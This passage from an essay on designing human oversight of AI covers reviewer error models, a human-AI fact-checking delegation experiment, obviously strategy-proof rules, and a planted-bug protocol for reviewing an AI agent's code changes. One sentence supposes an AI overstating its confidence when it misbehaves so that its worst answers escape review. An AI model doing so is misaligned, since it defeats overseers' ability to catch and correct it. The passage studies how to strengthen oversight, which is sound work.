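These experiments modelled the attacker's errors, while a computer chose the defender's strategy. When people audit AI systems, the inspector makes the human errors. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) studies this case theoretically and finds that a more error-prone defender chooses her best investment less often and loses more when attacked. Yang and colleagues suggest that a security agency could start close to the standard equilibrium and adjust as it collects data. For a reviewer's bonus,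 that would mean starting with almost no margin. It seems safer to assume a low λ at first and reduce the bonus if reviewers turn out to be more precise than assumed.

### Measuring how people respond

Agarwal and colleagues avoid modelling why people respond as they do. In their fact-checking experiment, people judged whether statements were true with the help of predictions from GPT-4o. The researchers described people's behaviour with one curve, *V*(*x*), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate, *x*, of the probability that it is true. The curve is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that it contains everything about people's behaviour that the designer needs.

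The researchers first calibrated the AI, so that about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% really were true. Then 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the AI's prediction on the screen, which gave an estimate of *V*(*x*) across the whole range. Without a person, the AI is right with probability *x* if it answers "true" and 1 − *x* if it answers "false". The best achievable accuracy at a given prediction is therefore:

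*W*(*x*) = max{*V*(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x*}

When the AI's prediction was 81%, people were right about 79% of the time, so the AI did better by itself. When its prediction was 57%, people were right about 64% of the time and did better than the AI. Under the best policy, the AI decides when its prediction is below 33% or above 69%, and people judge the statements in between.

The designer must also decide whether to show people the predictions for those statements. Suppose the AI gives one statement a 40% chance of being true and another a 60% chance. The designer can show both numbers, or say only that half of such statements are true. Showing them is better if the average of *V*(0.4) and *V*(0.6) is higher than *V*(0.5). This holds for every such pair if *V* curves upward, which it approximately did, so the best policy is to show the predictions. But *V* was fairly flat in the middle, so the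 researchers expected little benefit from showing them.

Five policies were then tested on new participants. When people got only the uncertain statements, without a prediction for each one, the AI decided a slightly wider range of cases, and people were told only that 57% of the statements they got were true.

| | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |
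| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything, with the prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with one of three coarse predictions | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything, without the prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who saw its prediction on every statement. Showing people the prediction on uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The policy reduced labour much more than it improved accuracy. The average time people spent per statement, across all statements, fell from about 45 seconds to 20 because the AI handled more than half of them.

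The same curve can be used to forecast results with a better AI. With web access, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, judged 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. If people decided every statement with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These forecasts assume that people respond to a 60% prediction from the new model as they did to one from GPT-4o.

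The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, but it could also depend on how the prediction is worded and on how much people's knowledge overlaps with the AI's. Suppose a person knows exactly what the AI knows. If the AI has no idea whether a statement is true, it predicts 50%, and she can only guess, so her accuracy is 50%. If the screen instead shows 50% as the average for a mixture of statements the AI knows to be true and statements it knows to be false, she sees the same number but her accuracy is 100%. The experiment had a mild version of this problem. People without predictions did better than the curve implied, probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also slightly easier for people.

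The curve also depends on pay. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct judgment and could win another $20, with better odds for more accurate answers. Agarwal and colleagues didn't design pay and disclosure together, so a principal that introduces a new bonus should remeasure the curve.

A policy that maximises accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. If an AI is 99% sure that a code change is safe, the policy approves the change automatically, though the remaining 1% may include a serious security hole. If the principal can measure damage, it can minimise expected damage instead. A harder problem is that the AI's confidence determines which cases people see, so an AI that had learned to overstate its confidence when it misbehaved could keep its worst answers away from reviewers. The method therefore works best for ordinary mistakes in many similar cases where the principal can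 establish the correct answers. The principal should still audit some automated decisions at random.

### Making the right choice easy to see

People sometimes misreport their preferences because they don't see that honesty is in their interest. The US programme that matches medical graduates with hospitals uses an algorithm that, for practical purposes, makes it best for applicants to rank jobs in their true order of preference. The programme prominently advises them to do this. Yet *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) cites a survey in which 17% of applicants said they had submitted a different order. In an experiment that used the same algorithm and paid participants according to the result, 23% of medical students misreported their preferences.

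A rule is *strategy-proof* if honesty is a person's best choice whatever others do. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposes a stricter standard. A rule is *obviously strategy-proof* if, at the point where any alternative first departs from honesty, the worst outcome honesty can lead to is at least as good as the best outcome the alternative can lead to.

Two kinds of auction illustrate the difference. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, someone who values the object at $40 should bid $40. Bidding $50 helps her win only when the highest rival bid is between $40 and $50, and then she pays more than the object is worth to her. To see that $40 is the better bid, she has to compare the two bids case by case, because a $50 bid might win the object for $30 and a $40 bid might win nothing. In an auction where the price rises until one bidder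 is left, she can stay in at $30 and plan to leave at $40. At worst she earns nothing, which is all she can earn by leaving at $30.

In an experiment by Kagel and colleagues, which Li describes, the rising-price and sealed auctions should in theory have produced the same price. The price matched the theory in 76% of the rising-price auctions but in no more than 20% of the sealed ones, where prices were still far from the prediction after 30 rounds.

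Li found a similar difference in a simpler game in which four people divided four cash prizes in order of priority. In one version they submitted ranked lists, and in the other they took turns choosing from the prizes that were left. In 36% of games with lists and 7% of games with turns, at least one player missed the prize that the best strategy would have secured. When people played only once for prizes twelve times as large, the figures were 40% and 8%. How the rules are described may matter as well as the order of decisions, since Li cites an experiment in which people bid more honestly in sealed auctions when the description made clear how similar they were to rising-price auctions.

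A bonus for correct decisions can't make checking obviously dominant, because a reviewer who accepts an answer that happens to be right earns the whole bonus without checking it. The reviewer has to consider how likely the answer is to be wrong to see that checking is better.

The principal has more scope to simplify what happens after the overseer finds a problem. If false alarms reduce the overseer's pay, she has to decide whether each report is worth the risk. The principal could instead promise that a report never reduces her pay and earns her $20 if a colleague confirms it. Her worst outcome from reporting is then her ordinary pay, which is also her best outcome from keeping quiet. Because this rule also removes the penalty for reporting sound code, the principal should ask for evidence that is hard to produce without a real bug, such as a test that the program fails.

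The overseer's instructions can then be short: submit any test that the program fails, because doing so never reduces your pay. She doesn't have to know how many bugs the principal has planted or which colleague will confirm her report. Li proves that people can recognise an obviously dominant strategy from this kind of partial description. For example, in a US auction that paid television stations to give up broadcast rights, most stations couldn't check the algorithm that set the offers, but each could see that it should keep accepting the falling offers until they fell below what its rights were worth to it.

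Simplifying the rule helps people who know the facts but are unsure what to do with them, but it doesn't help them find the facts. Li points out that a multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy, which is to give the right answers, however hard the questions are.

### Testing a code-review protocol

Suppose a company's AI agent writes changes to its software and a person must approve each one. The company plants a bug in 10% of changes and pays reviewers a bonus *b* for every bug they report with a failing test. Before adopting this protocol, the company should write down what everyone could gain or lose.

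A reviewer can read a change quickly or spend three more minutes running the program and writing tests. At $12 an hour, she values those minutes at 60 cents. Assume that a careful check finds 80% of planted bugs and a quick read finds 20%. Serious real bugs appear in one change in 500, too rarely to affect her choice much. A careful check is then better for her than a quick read by:

0.10 × (0.80 − 0.20) × *b* − 0.60 = 0.06*b* − 0.60

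She breaks even at a $10 bonus. The table adds the logit prediction, with λ at 5 per dollar as a first guess.

| Bonus | Gain from a careful check | Careful checks | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.60 | 5% | 23% |
| $10 | $0.00 | 50% | 50% |
| $15 | $0.30 | 82% | 69% |
| $20 | $0.60 | 95% | 77% |

The $20 bonus costs the company about $1.54 per change. If reviewers catch real bugs at the same rate as planted ones, that comes to about $1,400 for each additional real bug they catch. If a missed bug costs less than that, the company shouldn't pay the bonus even if reviewers respond exactly as predicted.

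The company should next predict the direction of each response before it collects any data, much as Agarwal and colleagues registered their policies before testing them. A larger bonus and a ready-made testing environment should each increase careful checking. If the environment halves the effort of checking, adding it to a $10 bonus should have the same effect as raising the bonus to $15. Planting twice as many bugs and halving the bonus should make no difference to a reviewer who responds only to average pay. A fine for unconfirmed reports should reduce both false alarms and reports of real bugs. If a result goes the other way, the company has probably left something out of the payoffs.

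Each group of reviewers should be large enough and differ from the comparison group in only one respect, unlike the groups in Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters. With about 46 planted bugs per group, the company has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 77%. To have the same chance of distinguishing 69% from 77%, it needs about 480 per group. If each reviewer sees 50 changes, five of them with planted bugs, 480 bugs require nearly 100 reviewers per group, and somewhat more if reviewers differ a lot in skill.

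The company should tell reviewers the true payment rule, including that one change in ten has a planted bug. To test whether the rule is behaviourally incentive-compatible, it could tell a separate group only that careful reviewing pays best. It should also ask reviewers what they would earn for a confirmed report and for an unconfirmed one, because a weak response to the incentives may only mean that they misunderstood the rule.

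The company should also use the trial to look for ways to collect the bonus without doing the work, as some participants did with the bonus for independent answers in the image experiment. Reviewers might learn what planted bugs look like, swap lists of them or submit tests that fail for trivial reasons. The company could pay a few people to earn as many bonuses as they can while reading as little code as possible. It could also plant both new bugs that its staff invent and old bugs that the agent made. If the $20 bonus raises the catch rate from 23% to 77% for invented bugs but only to 30% for the agent's own, reviewers are mostly learning to recognise the invented ones.

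If professional engineers will do the job, the company should follow a successful trial with online workers by repeating it with experienced engineers, at their normal pay and over several weeks. For an engineer who values her time at $90 an hour, three minutes are worth $4.50, so her break-even bonus is $75, and the $20 bonus will have almost no effect. With practice, engineers may make better choices, but they may also learn to game the rule.

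The final trial should use the rate of planted bugs that the company intends to keep. If it plants bugs in only 2% of changes, the bonus has to rise from $20 to $100 to give a risk-neutral reviewer the same incentive, and reviewers may still miss a larger share of them because they are rarer. When the company replaces the agent, it should update the planted bugs to match the new agent's mistakes and test again.
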